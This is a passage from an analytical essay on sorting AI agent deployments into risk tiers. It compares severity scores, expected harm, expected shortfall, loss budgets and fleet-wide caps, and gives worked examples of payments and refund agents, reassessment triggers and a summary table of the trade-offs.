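The budget covers one session, so preventing harm from building up over many sessions or across a fleet requires a wider cap. If each of the 10,000 deployments can lose $50,000, a company could limit the fleet's total exposure to $10 million by running only 200 at a time, or by cutting each one's permissions so that it could lose no more than $1,000. Either limit holds whether or not the deployments share a flaw. But if failures are independent, the company gives up most of the fleet's capacity in order to prevent a larger loss that would almost never happen.

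A cap can cost much less when only extreme losses reach it. If the company capped each new agent's losses at $100,000 a month, it would not need to know which agent is which, and the Pareto agent's expected shortfall would fall from $110,000 to about $31,000. The Pareto agent would reach the cap only about once in a century, and the exponential agent practically never would.

Budgets are less useful against the refund agent's errors because software can count refunds but cannot identify which ones are mistakes. A cap on total refunds would stop a sudden surge but still allow the usual $400,000 of errors, so the company would still need to audit a sample of cases.

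### Controls for every tier, and when to reassess

Every rule will sometimes put a system in too low a tier, so every tier should have tested backups, an emergency stop, logs, and a named person with the authority to use the stop. Automated monitoring is harder to justify everywhere because of its cost, but a lighter version might be enough for simple systems.

A tier can also become wrong after the assessment. Caputo and colleagues recommend reassessing a system throughout its life, including after release if its abilities improve or the threats around it change. For example, a new tool might make an old model more capable, or a skilled group of attackers might appear. Three more triggers for reassessment follow from the examples here.

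The first is growth in volume. If the refund agent handled 500,000 cases a month at the same error rate, it would lose $100,000 a month, so a company that scores it by monthly loss should move it to Tier 2. The company could set that threshold in advance and use software to track the number of cases.

New permissions should also prompt a review. Giving an agent a 21st permission creates 20 new pairs of permissions, which a reviewer who looks only at the new permission would miss.

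The third trigger is a near miss. Suppose the payments company thinks its checks catch nine in ten wrong transfers before any money leaves. If the chance of a loss is 1 in 1,000 a month, it should see about one near miss every nine years. The chance of three in one year would be only about 1 in 5,000, so the original estimate is probably much too low. The company should apply the stricter tier until it has investigated. Without a rule like that, it could carry on, as OpenAI did when it resumed its tests in July 2026.

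Triggered reassessments take staff time, and a company that updates its agents every week could end up doing them constantly. It could reduce the work by reviewing only changes that might move an agent into a different tier.

### The case for keeping severity scores

Most of these ideas refine tiering without replacing it. A company that uses expected harm or expected shortfall still sorts its agents into a few classes with set controls. Muruaga's budget still requires a severity score for each resource, and re-tiering triggers only make sense if there are tiers. A fleet-wide cap is an exception, because it limits the total even if every agent is in the wrong tier.

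The defender could add that an invented probability can be worse than an honest severity score. To show that the payments agent's monthly chance of a loss is no more than 1 in 1,000, the company would need about 250 years of records without a loss. A product team that wanted lighter controls could write "1 in 10,000", and nobody could prove it wrong. The $250,000 figure is easier to check because it follows from the limit on what the agent can pay. Anterola and colleagues' sevenfold disagreement over one success rate shows how far apart two reasonable methods can be, even in a field with better data than most.

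Both points are reasonable, but a severity score also depends on a judgment of probability whenever someone decides which outcomes are realistic. And even when one of the numbers is uncertain, multiplying them often gives a clear enough result. The refund agent's expected harm is higher than the payments agent's unless the payments agent loses $250,000 more than 1.6 times a month, so the estimate of 1 in 1,000 would have to be too low by a factor of 1,600 to change the order.

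The defender's case is stronger for the 10,000 deployments. Their expected shortfall is either $222,000 or $5 million, depending on whether they share a flaw, and years without a failure would not show whether they do. A severity score of $500 million for the whole fleet at least shows the possible loss. An assessor can test whether the expected shortfall calculation is useful by running it with the lowest and highest plausible probabilities. If the tier changes, the assessor should report the range and set the tier by severity until better evidence arrives.

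| Rule | What the assessor must know | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic worst outcome | Severity, and which outcomes are too unlikely | Large single losses above the cut-off | Volume, shared flaws and rarer disasters | Little work, but false reassurance |
| Worst possible outcome | What the permissions allow | Any disaster someone can describe | How likely or frequent a harm is | Nearly everything lands in the top tier |
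| Expected harm | The probability and size of each outcome | Many small losses, and the value of each control | Ruin, and whether losses arrive together | Data collection, and false precision where data are missing |
| Expected shortfall | The shape of losses beyond the cut-off | Heavy tails and shared flaws | Differences among losses within the tail | Modelling that is hard to check |
| Budgets and fleet-wide caps | How much harm is tolerable, and what each action could add | Accumulation and joint failures, up to the cap | Harm that software cannot count | Legitimate work that the limit blocks |
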